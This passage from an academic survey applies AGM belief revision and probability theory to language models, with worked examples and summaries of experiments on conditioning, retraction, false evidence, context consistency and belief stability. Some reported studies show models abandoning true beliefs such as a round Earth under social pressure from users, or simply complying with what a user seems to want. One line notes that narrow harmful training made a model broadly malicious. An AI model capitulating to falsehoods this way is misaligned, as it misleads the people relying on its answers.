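| w1 (both true) | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| w2 (only *p*) | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| w3 (only *q*) | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| w4 (neither) | 1.22 | 1.07 |

The argument depends on whether fine-tuning aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they *believe* to be true. They also point out that a fine-tuned model remains subject to its earlier task of matching incoherent text. When it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is being irrational or reproducing its training data. To separate the two, they suggest training models on text with a known amount of incoherence. They report that the models' probabilities tracked the text's incoherence in such experiments, which they take as support for the view that rational norms influence models. The result seems equally compatible with models that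 simply learn their data.

Dragonevskiy's experiments test more directly whether training for truth produces coherence. Training the small Qwen model only to answer factual questions correctly raised its accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83%. However, its incoherence on negation did not fall, and its incoherence on groups of three statements rose from about 0.004 to 0.020. Training for coherence without enough pressure towards truth also failed in about half the runs. Some models gave everything a probability of 0.5, while others became confident and consistent but no longer accurate.

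A norm can apply to a model that violates it, so these results don't refute Hofweber and colleagues. But for the same reason, we can't predict a model's answers from the norm alone. We would also need a claim about how the norm affects behaviour, for example that a truth-tuned model will give up one of two contradictory answers when someone points out the conflict.

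## Belief revision when a model receives new information

An agent that finds a contradiction among its beliefs, or learns something that conflicts with them, has to give something up, and logic alone does not determine what. The standard theory of how to respond to new information is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. For a language model, new information usually arrives as a sentence in the prompt. If the model's answers reflect a plausibility ordering, that ordering should predict how the answers change.

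### The AGM postulates

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains every sentence that follows from it. Three operations change K. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, lists eight postulates for revision. Cn(X) stands for everything that follows logically from X.

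| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The agent believes everything that follows from its new beliefs |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the news |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the news |
| Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K * p | If the news is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all |
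| Congruence | If Cn(p) = Cn(q), then K * p = K * q | The wording of the news makes no difference |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Consistent news leads to consistent beliefs |
| Conjunction 1 | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning "p and q" gives no beliefs beyond those from revising by p and then adding q |
| Conjunction 2 | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the beliefs revised by p, learning "p and q" gives all of those beliefs |

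Grove's theorem connects the postulates with revision by spheres, in which the agent keeps only the most plausible worlds that fit the new information. Grove proved that revision by any system of spheres satisfies all eight postulates. He also proved the converse, that every revision operation satisfying the postulates gives the same results as revision by some system of spheres around the agent's beliefs.

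Preservation is the principle that an agent keeps all its existing beliefs when it learns something compatible with them. The innermost sphere contains the worlds compatible with everything the agent believes. If p is true in some of those worlds, revising by p only removes the ones where p is false. The agent's old beliefs were true in every world in the sphere, so they are still true in every world that remains.

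The converse is useful for language models because researchers could test the postulates without first finding an ordering. With finitely many worlds, they could then recover the ordering by comparing worlds in pairs. To compare towns C and D, they would tell the model that the composer was born in one of them and see which one it believes is the birthplace. If it leaves both open, they rank equally.

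### Giving up a belief without replacing it

In contraction, an agent gives up a belief p by adding the most plausible worlds where p is false to its compatible worlds. In the French example, with the ordering w1 < w2 < w4 < w3, the believer starts with only w1. To give up the belief that parliament sits in Paris, it adds w2, where Paris is the capital but parliament sits elsewhere. It then has no view about whether parliament sits in Paris but still believes that Paris is the capital.

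Revision and contraction can each be defined in terms of the other. The Levi identity, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, defines revising K by new information p as first giving up ¬p and then adding p. The Harper identity defines K ÷ p as the set of sentences in both K and K * ¬p.

Under Recovery, one of the postulates for contraction, an agent that gives up p and then adds it again must regain all its old beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learn that the book is a novel, and give up the belief that she had a child. A reliable source then tells you that she had a child. Recovery requires you to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel.

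### Repeated revision

AGM supplies no new ordering of the worlds for the next revision. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates to fill this gap. In terms of worlds, they require the following when an agent revises by p:

- Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves.
- Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves.
- If a world where p is true was more plausible than one where p is false, it stays more plausible.
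- If a world where p is true was at least as plausible as one where p is false, it stays at least as plausible.

These conditions allow more than one way to revise beliefs. Suppose the believer in the French example learns that Paris is not the capital. *Lexicographic* revision moves every world that fits the news ahead of every world that doesn't, which gives w4 < w3 < w1 < w2. *Natural* revision moves only the most plausible world that fits the news to the front, which gives w4 < w1 < w2 < w3. Either way, the believer now thinks that neither the capital nor parliament is in Paris.

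The two methods give different results when the believer next learns that parliament does sit in Paris. After lexicographic revision, the believer moves to w3 and still denies that Paris is the capital. After natural revision, it moves to w1 and again believes that Paris is the capital, even though it had just accepted news that Paris is not.

Unlike an AGM agent, a language model normally still has every earlier sentence of the conversation in its prompt, so it can treat all the new information as one long conjunction instead of revising step by step. In that case the order of the sentences should make no difference.

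### Revising a distribution of answers

In the composer example, the model outputs town A with probability 0.46, B with 0.30, C with 0.14 and D with 0.10. The stable sets gave the spheres {A, B}, {A, B, C} and all four towns. Suppose the new information is that the composer was not born in A. B is the only town in the innermost sphere consistent with this information, so revision by spheres gives the belief that the composer was born in B.

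The probabilistic rules for full belief start by conditioning the distribution on the new information. This removes A and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.54, which gives B about 0.56, C 0.26 and D 0.19. Goodman and Salow's rule with t = 0.75 keeps C, because B is the only more probable answer and 0.56 is below 0.75. B and C together have about 0.81, which is above 0.75, so the rule excludes D and the model believes "B or C".

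Before the news, the model believed "A or B" under Goodman and Salow's rule. The news was compatible with that belief, so Preservation requires the model to keep it. The model would then also believe B, which follows from "A or B" and "not A". Under Goodman and Salow's rule, the model instead stops believing "A or B".

Lin and Kelly's rule with t = 0.5 happens to give B, because C would need at least half of B's probability, about 0.28, to avoid being ruled out. But if C had started with 0.16 and D with 0.08, the model would have lost its belief in "A or B" under this rule too. C would have been ruled out at first only because A was so much more probable, and the news removed A.

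Goodman and Salow defend such losses with the example of the fair coin flipped until it lands heads. With t = 0.99, you start by believing that heads will come within seven flips. The first flip lands tails. You are now in the same position as at the start, but one flip later, so you believe that heads will come by the eighth flip and no longer believe that it will come by the seventh. Yet a tail on the first flip was compatible with your initial belief. If you obeyed Preservation through six tails in a row, you would have to believe that the seventh flip of a fair coin will land heads.

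The same argument applies to the composer. After the news, B has a probability of only 0.56, which is little support for a full belief. So a model that drops a belief after receiving news compatible with it violates AGM, but has not necessarily reasoned badly.

Some rules also add beliefs that AGM forbids. Under AGM, learning something an agent already believes should not change its beliefs. Suppose the model learns "A or B", which it already believes. Conditioning raises the probability of A to 0.61, and {A} becomes stable, so under the stability rule the model now believes that the composer was born in A. Leitgeb considers his theory compatible with AGM because the agent may adopt a higher threshold after learning "A or B", but Goodman and Salow reply that stability does not require this.

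The next table compares the rules on five principles that AGM entails. The results hold when new information changes the ratio between two answers' probabilities only if it rules one of them out, a condition that Goodman and Salow call orthogonality. The stability column describes their strengthened version of Leitgeb's theory.

| Principle | AGM | Stability | Lin and Kelly | Goodman and Salow | Lockean |
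|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible news removes no belief (Preservation) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compatible news reverses no belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| News already believed adds no belief | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| News already believed removes no belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| News already believed reverses no belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the threshold is above about 0.62 |

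The Lockean thesis accounts for belief revision worst, because it lets a model lose a belief by learning something it already believed. At a threshold of 0.85, a model that assigns a probability of 0.86 to "not C" and 0.90 to "not D" believes both. If it then learns "not D", the probability of "not C" falls to 0.84, and the model no longer believes "not C".

"The composer was not born in A" satisfies orthogonality, but most evidence does not. For example, a record that the composer sang in a cathedral choir might favour C over B without excluding either. Such evidence can reverse a belief even when it is compatible with that belief. In the trick-deck example, suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the question is which deck you hold. You start by believing that the deck is ordinary. Drawing an ace of spades is compatible with that, but it raises the probability of the trick deck from 0.10 to about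 0.855, so you now believe that you hold the trick deck.

### Predicting the next answers

Three different processes in language models go by the name of revision:

- **Conditioning.** A researcher removes the excluded answers from the old distribution and rescales the rest. The model itself does nothing.
- **Adding a sentence to the prompt.** The model produces a new answer distribution from the longer text, with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).
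- **Changing the weights.** Developers train or edit the model, which can change its answers in every later conversation.

Conditioning gives a prediction, and adding a sentence to the prompt tests it. For the composer, the test would go like this:

1. Sample answers to "Where was the composer born?" in fresh conversations at temperature 1, and work out the distribution and its spheres.
2. Record what they predict for the news that the composer was not born in A: about 56% B, 26% C and 19% D, with B as the strongest belief by the spheres.
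3. Add the news to the prompt and sample again.
4. Compare the new answers with the prediction.

If the percentages match, the model updates as conditioning requires. If they don't match but B, C and D stay in the same order, the plausibility ordering still predicted that order correctly. But if D comes first, the original ordering described how often the model gave each answer, not how it revises its beliefs, so it would be a mistake to call it the model's plausibility ordering.

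The test is hardest where a model is most confident. If 97 of 100 answers are "Paris", the prediction for "not Paris" is based on only three answers.

The new information should also concern a fact that does not change. Suppose you know that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If someone tells you that the book is there, you can conclude that the magazine isn't. But if they tell you that they have just put a book there, you can't, because the magazine may already have been there. Logicians call the second case *updating*, and it follows different rules from revision. A model that reads "the capital is now Lyon" could reasonably interpret this as a change since its training. Statements about composers' birthplaces avoid this ambiguity because a birthplace can't change.

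### Bayesian updating in context

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, come close to this test, with evidence that favours one answer without excluding the others. For two hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' theorem gives

P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other.

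In one item, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The experimenters measured the probability the model assigned to each author's name with and without the evidence, and to the evidence after each name. They then compared the change in the model's odds with the change its own likelihoods implied, making 6,460 such comparisons per model.

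The actual and expected changes correlated in every model, and more strongly in larger ones. Among the models listed in detail, the correlation ranged from 0.48 for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. The changes went in the same direction in 64 to 76% of cases. But every model changed its odds too little. The slope of actual against expected changes (in logarithms) was below 1 for every model and only 0.48 for the same Qwen model. When that model's likelihoods implied multiplying the odds by 9, it would typically have multiplied them by about 3.

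Random error in measuring the expected changes may explain part of this shortfall, because it flattens the slope. The results also cover only pre-trained models, and Imran and colleagues warn that token probabilities may not reflect the beliefs that guide action. Still, the old probabilities helped predict the new ones, which was not guaranteed.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models sequences of flips of a biased coin. The models updated their probabilities in a broadly Bayesian way, and their errors came mainly from poor starting probabilities. The models also treated explicit statements in the prompt about the coin's bias as weaker evidence than a run of flips.

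More recent models can do much better when they are allowed to reason and write programs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, which generates fictional protein classes, experiments and the probabilities that link them. The model chooses experiments, reads the results and states its probabilities, which are then compared with the correct ones. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also use code, they came close to the correct probabilities even where no formula gives the answer.

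These results show that a model can work out what a believer with given starting probabilities should think, but not that its own opinions change in the same way, because ProteinWorld supplies the starting probabilities and the facts are fictional. Filbry and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that models weight evidence by its position in the prompt, although the order of the pieces of news in a conjunction should not matter.

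### Keeping and withdrawing conclusions

Other experiments test whether models change their conclusions when they should. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya et al., 2024) introduced an early one, Belief-R, based on a classic psychological task. The model first reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It concludes that she will study late. The expected answer changes to "she may or may not" after the model reads that she will study late if the library stays open. The original conclusion should stand if the model instead reads that she will study late if she has textbooks to read.

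The dataset has 1,074 items of the first kind and 670 of the second. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models and found that those better at changing their conclusions were often worse at keeping them.

However, Belief-R is a questionable test of AGM. Taken literally, the sentence about the library is compatible with everything the model believed, and the conclusion still follows from the first two premises, so Preservation requires the model to keep the conclusion. The expected answer, which is to give it up, is right only if the reader takes the sentence to mean that the student will study late *only* if the library stays open. People often read it that way, but then the item tests whether a model understands what speakers imply as much as whether it can revise its beliefs.

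Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, avoid some of this ambiguity by withdrawing a premise. In their simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has it, the one with the highest score. The user tells the model that B has priority, and the model chooses B. The user then withdraws that statement and asks again. The model should still choose B in the half of cases where B also has the highest score, and should switch to the highest-scoring candidate in the other half.

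Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all got the first answer right. After some of the evidence was withdrawn, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Having the models write a short explanation before answering raised the lower figure to 74.5%. Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Fine-tuning helped much more than this instruction on the kind of task used in training, but the improvement carried over only modestly to other kinds.

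Under AGM, the failures to keep an answer are more serious than the failures to change one. Withdrawing "B has priority" is a contraction, so the agent should keep the worlds where B has priority and add the closest worlds where B does not. If B also has the highest score, B is the right choice in all of these worlds. If A has the highest score, B is right in some and A in others, so contraction alone does not determine the choice. The expected answer in that case, A, follows only because the task treats a missing priority as no priority.

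Some models may have been too ready to change their answers. On the FOLIO logic problems, they were right 63.1% of the time at first. After the withdrawal, they were right 81.3% of the time when the answer should change and 30.9% when it should stay the same, as one would expect if a withdrawal prompted a new answer regardless of the remaining evidence. Some written explanations in the candidate task suggest a more specific error, in which the model excluded a candidate altogether when it lost priority.

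### Changing the weights

Developers can also change a model's answers by editing its weights. Wilie and colleagues follow Hofweber and colleagues in objecting that such editing is not a rational process of the model itself. The difference is similar to that between persuading someone and operating on their brain. AGM does not include this distinction, because it relates the beliefs before a change to the beliefs after it, regardless of how the change was made.

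AGM can therefore supply tests for an edit. Suppose developers edit a model so that it places the French parliament in Versailles. Success requires the model to give the new answer, Congruence requires it to give the same answer to equivalent wordings of the question, and Closure requires it to accept what follows from that answer.

But an edit could pass all eight tests and still ruin the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one operation satisfies the AGM postulates even though, whenever new information conflicts with the old beliefs, it keeps only that information and its consequences. A model edited this way could lose its beliefs about chemistry along with those about Versailles. Logicians have proposed further postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information, and developers who edit models would need something similar.

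Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, applies belief revision theory to ordinary training. He considers small networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs can serve as a possible world, and a formula of propositional logic can describe when an output is 1. Training produces a sequence of belief sets, which Aravanis models with lexicographic revision and a matching form of contraction.

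This result shows that the Darwiche–Pearl framework can describe how such networks learn, but not that it predicts what a network will learn next. Extending the description to language models would also be difficult, because their answers are probabilistic and there are far too many possible prompts to list.

### False statements in the prompt

So far the news has mostly been true or harmless to accept. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, also gave models false evidence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions and stated their confidence, first without evidence and then with several kinds of it. These are the results for science questions:

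| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Correct | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Every sentence replaced by a conflicting one | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Correct, plus conflicting versions of half the sentences | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |

Correct evidence raised confidence and accuracy. False evidence lowered accuracy, but both models still answered more than half the questions correctly, so they did not simply adopt whatever the prompt contained. The confidence figures are harder to interpret because they measure confidence in whichever answer the model gave. If false evidence makes a model switch answers, the figures before and after the switch measure confidence in two different propositions.

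The last row describes contradictory evidence. Under AGM, an agent that accepts a contradiction believes everything, since everything follows from a contradiction. The models performed about as well as they did with correct evidence alone. This resembles *selective revision*, in which the agent accepts only part of the new information.

When a model does go along with a false statement, it is not obvious what has happened. Suppose a user writes that Lyon is the capital of France, and the model then answers "Lyon" when asked for the capital. There are at least three possible explanations:

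- **Revision.** The model now believes, at least in this conversation, that Lyon is the capital. It should then also send a traveller with business at a French ministry to Lyon.
- **Supposition.** The model works out what would be true if Lyon were the capital but still believes that Paris is. It should then say "Paris" if the user asks what is actually the case.
- **Compliance.** The model gives the answer the user seems to want. It may then repeat "Lyon" without drawing any consequences, and may return to "Paris" for a different reader.

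Revision is especially hard to separate from supposition because doxastic logic represents both with the same ordering. An experimenter could ask a model, "If the composer was not born in A, where was the composer born?" and compare its answers with those it gives after being told that the composer was not born in A. Matching answers would support using one ordering for both, but they would not show whether the model had accepted the statement or only supposed it.

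The distinction matters most for Success. Baltag and colleagues explain that their logic assumes the agent completely trusts new information. Success is trivial for supposition, since whatever someone supposes is true within the supposition. For compliance, Success describes only what the model says. If deference is revision, a model that always satisfied Success would believe whatever the last user told it, which is a poor way to form true beliefs.

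According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success, the postulate that an agent always accepts the new information, is the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, even for ideal agents. In *screened revision*, some core beliefs are immune, and the agent rejects information that conflicts with them. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent accepts only sentences from a set of credible ones. Either could describe a model that accepts a correction about an obscure composer but not about the capital of France. To predict anything with them, researchers would have to specify the core beliefs or credible sentences before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise they could explain any rejection by adding the rejected sentence's negation to the core beliefs.

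In the composer example, the first step is to check whether the model has accepted that A was not the birthplace, by asking about A directly and by setting a task that depends on the answer. If the model has not accepted this, a mismatch between its later answers and the predicted 56% for B would not be evidence against the ordering.

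## Stability across contexts and the question of who holds the belief

Doxastic logic describes one agent in one state, and that state changes only when the agent learns something. A language model's answers also change when someone rewords the question, adds an unrelated sentence before it or asks the model to play a character. If the answers about a composer's birthplace depend on these changes, a hundred answers to one prompt do not identify a set of possible worlds for the model as a whole.

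Suppose a user mentions that it is raining in Lisbon before asking where the composer was born. The remark is compatible with everything the model believes and is unrelated to the composer, so under AGM the model's beliefs about the composer should not change. If the answers change, either they are a poor measure of belief or the model has more than one belief state.

Averaging over prompts does not solve the problem, because it hides how the answers depend on wording. Suppose the model answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% under one wording, and the reverse under another. Combining the two samples equally gives a 50–50 split, so the model counts as having no view between A and B, although it favours one of them under each wording. A model that split its answers evenly under both wordings would give the same result.

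### Cross-contextual consistency

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measure how far a model's answers shift when the context changes but the task does not. They start from possible worlds built from basic statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe". Because a model's answers vary, they treat it as a mixture of views, in which each world v has a probability P(v). If M(f) is the set of worlds where f is true, the probability that a prompt f entails a response g is

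P(f ⊨ g) = 1 − Σ P(v), summed over the worlds in M(f) that are not in M(g).

In the French example, let w1, w2, w3 and w4 have probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. w2 is the only world where Paris is the capital but parliament sits elsewhere, so "Paris is the capital" entails "parliament sits in Paris" with probability 0.8, whereas the conditional probability is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The formula gives the probability of an "if … then" statement in elementary logic, which is high whenever the "if" part is improbable, so a prompt with probability 0.01 would entail every response with probability at least 0.99.

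Wu and colleagues do not estimate this quantity directly. They measure consistency across prompts instead, with a score called C3:

C3(x; E) = 1 − D(P(Y | x), P^E(Y | x))

Here x is the question and E is a set of sentences to put in front of it, one at a time. P(Y | x) is the answer distribution for the question alone, P^E(Y | x) is the average of the distributions with each sentence added, and D is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1.

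GPT-4.1 wrote the added sentences, which had to stay on the general topic without hinting at the answer. For example, a statement that many tourists had visited an ancient castle came before an arithmetic question about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers per item with added sentences and 30 without, for 16 main models on six benchmarks. They tested how well C3 and three other scores separated correct answers from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

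| Benchmark | C3 | Self-consistency | Paraphrasing | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

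Self-consistency measures agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, so it is close to the sampling frequencies from which the construction starts. C3 did better than self-consistency on every benchmark, though sometimes only slightly. It was also much better calibrated on SimpleQA, where its confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.166, compared with 0.393 for self-consistency. This suggests that many wrong answers look settled only because researchers keep repeating the same prompt.

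These figures, like most earlier comparisons of confidence measures, concern correctness rather than belief. Wu and colleagues found that models consistently gave wrong answers across contexts on many of the statistics questions. They called these cases "biased", but the answers could also express firm false beliefs.

The results also depend on the added sentences being neutral. In a check on 26 models, the sentences did not systematically raise or lower the number of correct answers to the statistics questions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that each sentence is neutral, since helpful and misleading ones could cancel each other out.

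### From prompts to worlds

Wu and colleagues match each prompt to one world, which is hard to accept. Every statement under consideration is either true or false in a given world, but a remark about tourists at a castle doesn't determine where the composer was born. If the model answers "A" after one neutral remark and "B" after another, it seems more natural to say that it has two belief states, as Stalnaker's proposal allows, than one state containing two worlds.

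Researchers could test whether a model is better described as a single uncertain believer or as separate, settled states by sampling many answers in each context. A single uncertain believer should give mixed answers in every context, while separate states should give nearly uniform answers within each context but different answers across contexts. Wu and colleagues remark that one answer typically dominates for any single prompt, which is why they vary the prompts. Where the dominant answer also changes with the context, separate states are the better description.

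C3 can miss this pattern because it compares the plain question with the *average* over contexts. Suppose the model answers the plain question "A" and "B" equally often, but always answers "A" after half of the added sentences and "B" after the other half. The average is also an even split, so C3 is 1, although the answer depends entirely on which sentence was added. Comparing the contexts with one another would reveal the difference.

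### Graded belief stability

A belief should survive irrelevant remarks, but it may also have to survive other things that the model considers possible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. The paper turns Leitgeb's idea of stability into a score with four steps:

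1. **Sort the statements.** A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. The most probable label determines whether the model counts as believing the statement, disbelieving it or suspending judgment.
2. **Set the threshold.** The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the statements the model believes.
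3. **Add a condition.** For each belief P and every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve, a second probe estimates Pr(P | x) from the model's activations for the sentence "Given x, P."
4. **Count the survivals.** The score γ(P) is the share of these statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t.

If there are 1,000 such statements and P stays above the threshold for 880 of them, γ(P) is 0.88. On the Humean thesis, P would be stable only if it stayed above the threshold for all 1,000. The graded score distinguishes a belief that fails for one statement from a belief that fails for almost all of them.

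The measure differs from the philosophical theories in two ways. A Lockean threshold must be above one half, but t can be lower because the most probable of three labels can have a probability only just above one third. A belief can then "survive" a condition even though "true" is no longer the most probable label. The conditions are also single statements from one dataset, whereas Leitgeb's theory covers every proposition compatible with the belief.

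*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports results for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The statements were about which countries cities are in, what drugs treat and what words mean. Sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", were examples of "neither".

| Result (medians across models) | Cities | Drugs | Words |
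|---|---|---|---|
| Average stability γ | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Share of variation in γ that the belief's own probability predicts | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the nearest coherent probabilities | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.062 |

The second row shows that stability is related to the strength of a belief but distinct from it. Models tended to agree on which beliefs were more stable than their probabilities would predict. The correlations were positive for 99% of pairs of models but modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Some of the agreement may be due to using the same statements and probing method for every model. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

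Almost none of the probabilities were exactly coherent, though most needed only small adjustments. Even a small adjustment can move a probability across the threshold, so the third row does not show that the stability scores would stay the same.

In a separate test, the experimenters paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then had a user disagree three times. The less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic, but the differences were small, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. This is weak evidence that the stability score predicts which answers a model will keep when a user disagrees.

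It is less clear that the second probe measures conditional probability. Its training labels depended only on whether x and P were each true, false or neither. The conditional took P's label unless x was false, in which case it was labelled "neither". The probe did not have to learn whether x counts for or against P, so a low score may have some other cause. An alternative estimate, which used sentences of the form "x and P", gave a positively correlated ranking of beliefs, but its scores were much closer to 1. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the numbers, and a score of 0.88 does not mean that a belief has an 88% chance of surviving new information.

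### Unfamiliar statements

Nonsense in the prompt can shift answers much more than these results might suggest. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) put 100 statements into the prompts of 21 open models, then asked whether a given true statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction when a model called the statement true without the added text but not with it.

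When the added text described invented cities, the median model retracted a little over half of its beliefs about real ones. When the text described places from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, it retracted 17 to 27%, depending on the selection. For word definitions, the figures were 49 to 67% for invented words and 29 to 34% for words from fiction. The fictional names had probably appeared in the models' training data, and the models' token probabilities also suggested that these names were more familiar than the invented ones.

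For an AGM agent, these retractions would be unjustified, because the location of Norminsk is irrelevant to whether Surat is in India. But a model that reads a hundred nonsense statements might reasonably infer that the questions are not about the real world. Moving from "true" to "neither" also counted as a retraction, so a model could retract a statement without calling it false. The retracted statements were often obscure or ambiguous, such as one placing Lima in the United States, since Ohio has a city called Lima.

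Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes, in which models retracted less than 8% of their beliefs on every topic. In this version, the experimenters labelled the extra statements "true" in the probe's training data but never put them in the prompt, so the model's activations stayed the same. The low retraction rate therefore does not show how the activations respond to a confusing context, or that the beliefs survive inside the model while its answers change.

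### Core beliefs

Some beliefs should survive nearly any conversation. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five candidates: that the Earth is not flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid rather than Barcelona is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They chose statements on which many other beliefs depend, though they considered the one about Madrid the most peripheral.

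They questioned eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. After a model rejected the false statement, the user put pressure on it without offering any evidence about the statement. The user appealed to friendship, argued that the model was merely repeating its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised how it argued. A model counted as capitulating if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

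Every model gave in on every statement in at least one run. Older models typically took three to eight turns. Some newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that they could not verify their own reasoning, then accepted that they therefore could not reject the particular claim.

These five beliefs would be obvious members of the protected core in screened revision, so the results count against using that theory to describe such conversations. But they do not show that models have no core beliefs. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving up a belief if it did so in even one of five runs, and they did not report how often this happened. They also did not test less central beliefs, so these five may still be better protected than most. They excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but they could not rule out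 that it was treating the exchange as hypothetical without saying so.

### Weights, conversations and characters

A model that ends one conversation by agreeing that the Earth is flat will normally deny it at the start of the next. Whether any belief has changed depends on what the believer is. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. The choice among the weights, a single conversation and a character matters most for building a set of possible worlds.

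All of a model's conversations share the same weights, which stay fixed while people talk to it, so on this view the flat-Earth conversation revised no belief. The prompt works more like a supposition, and the weights determine what the model says under each supposition. The usual objection is that a model's behaviour varies so much across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it well.

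Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead that people interact with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar candidate, the virtual instance, which is the model as it processes one conversation, regardless of which computers it runs on. As a model processes text, it stores internal results and uses them to produce later words. In one case, a representation of "rabbit" was active in Claude before it began a line of verse ending in that word. The stored results therefore connect the parts of a conversation more closely than the transcript alone would.

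When a service switches models during a conversation, the new model has to reread the transcript and compute its own internal results. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different mind takes over, while Chalmers counts the continuing thread as one individual.

Evidence from activations suggests that some of a model's opinions depend on the conversation more than others. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers in the activations of Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. The classifications reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed roughly the same for basic science. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. So a set of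 possible worlds assigned to the weights might describe a model's opinions about physics well, but not its opinions about itself.

A character is a third candidate for the holder of the belief. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that recurs across conversations, such as the helpful assistant's. They distinguish personas from shallower roles, partly because of experiments in Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). The experiments used a probe to score statements on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. The table shows how three kinds of training changed Llama 3.3 70B.

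| Training | Rise in the score of false statements | Defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of speaking as a historical figure | 0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful examples that made the model broadly malicious | 0.28 | 56% |

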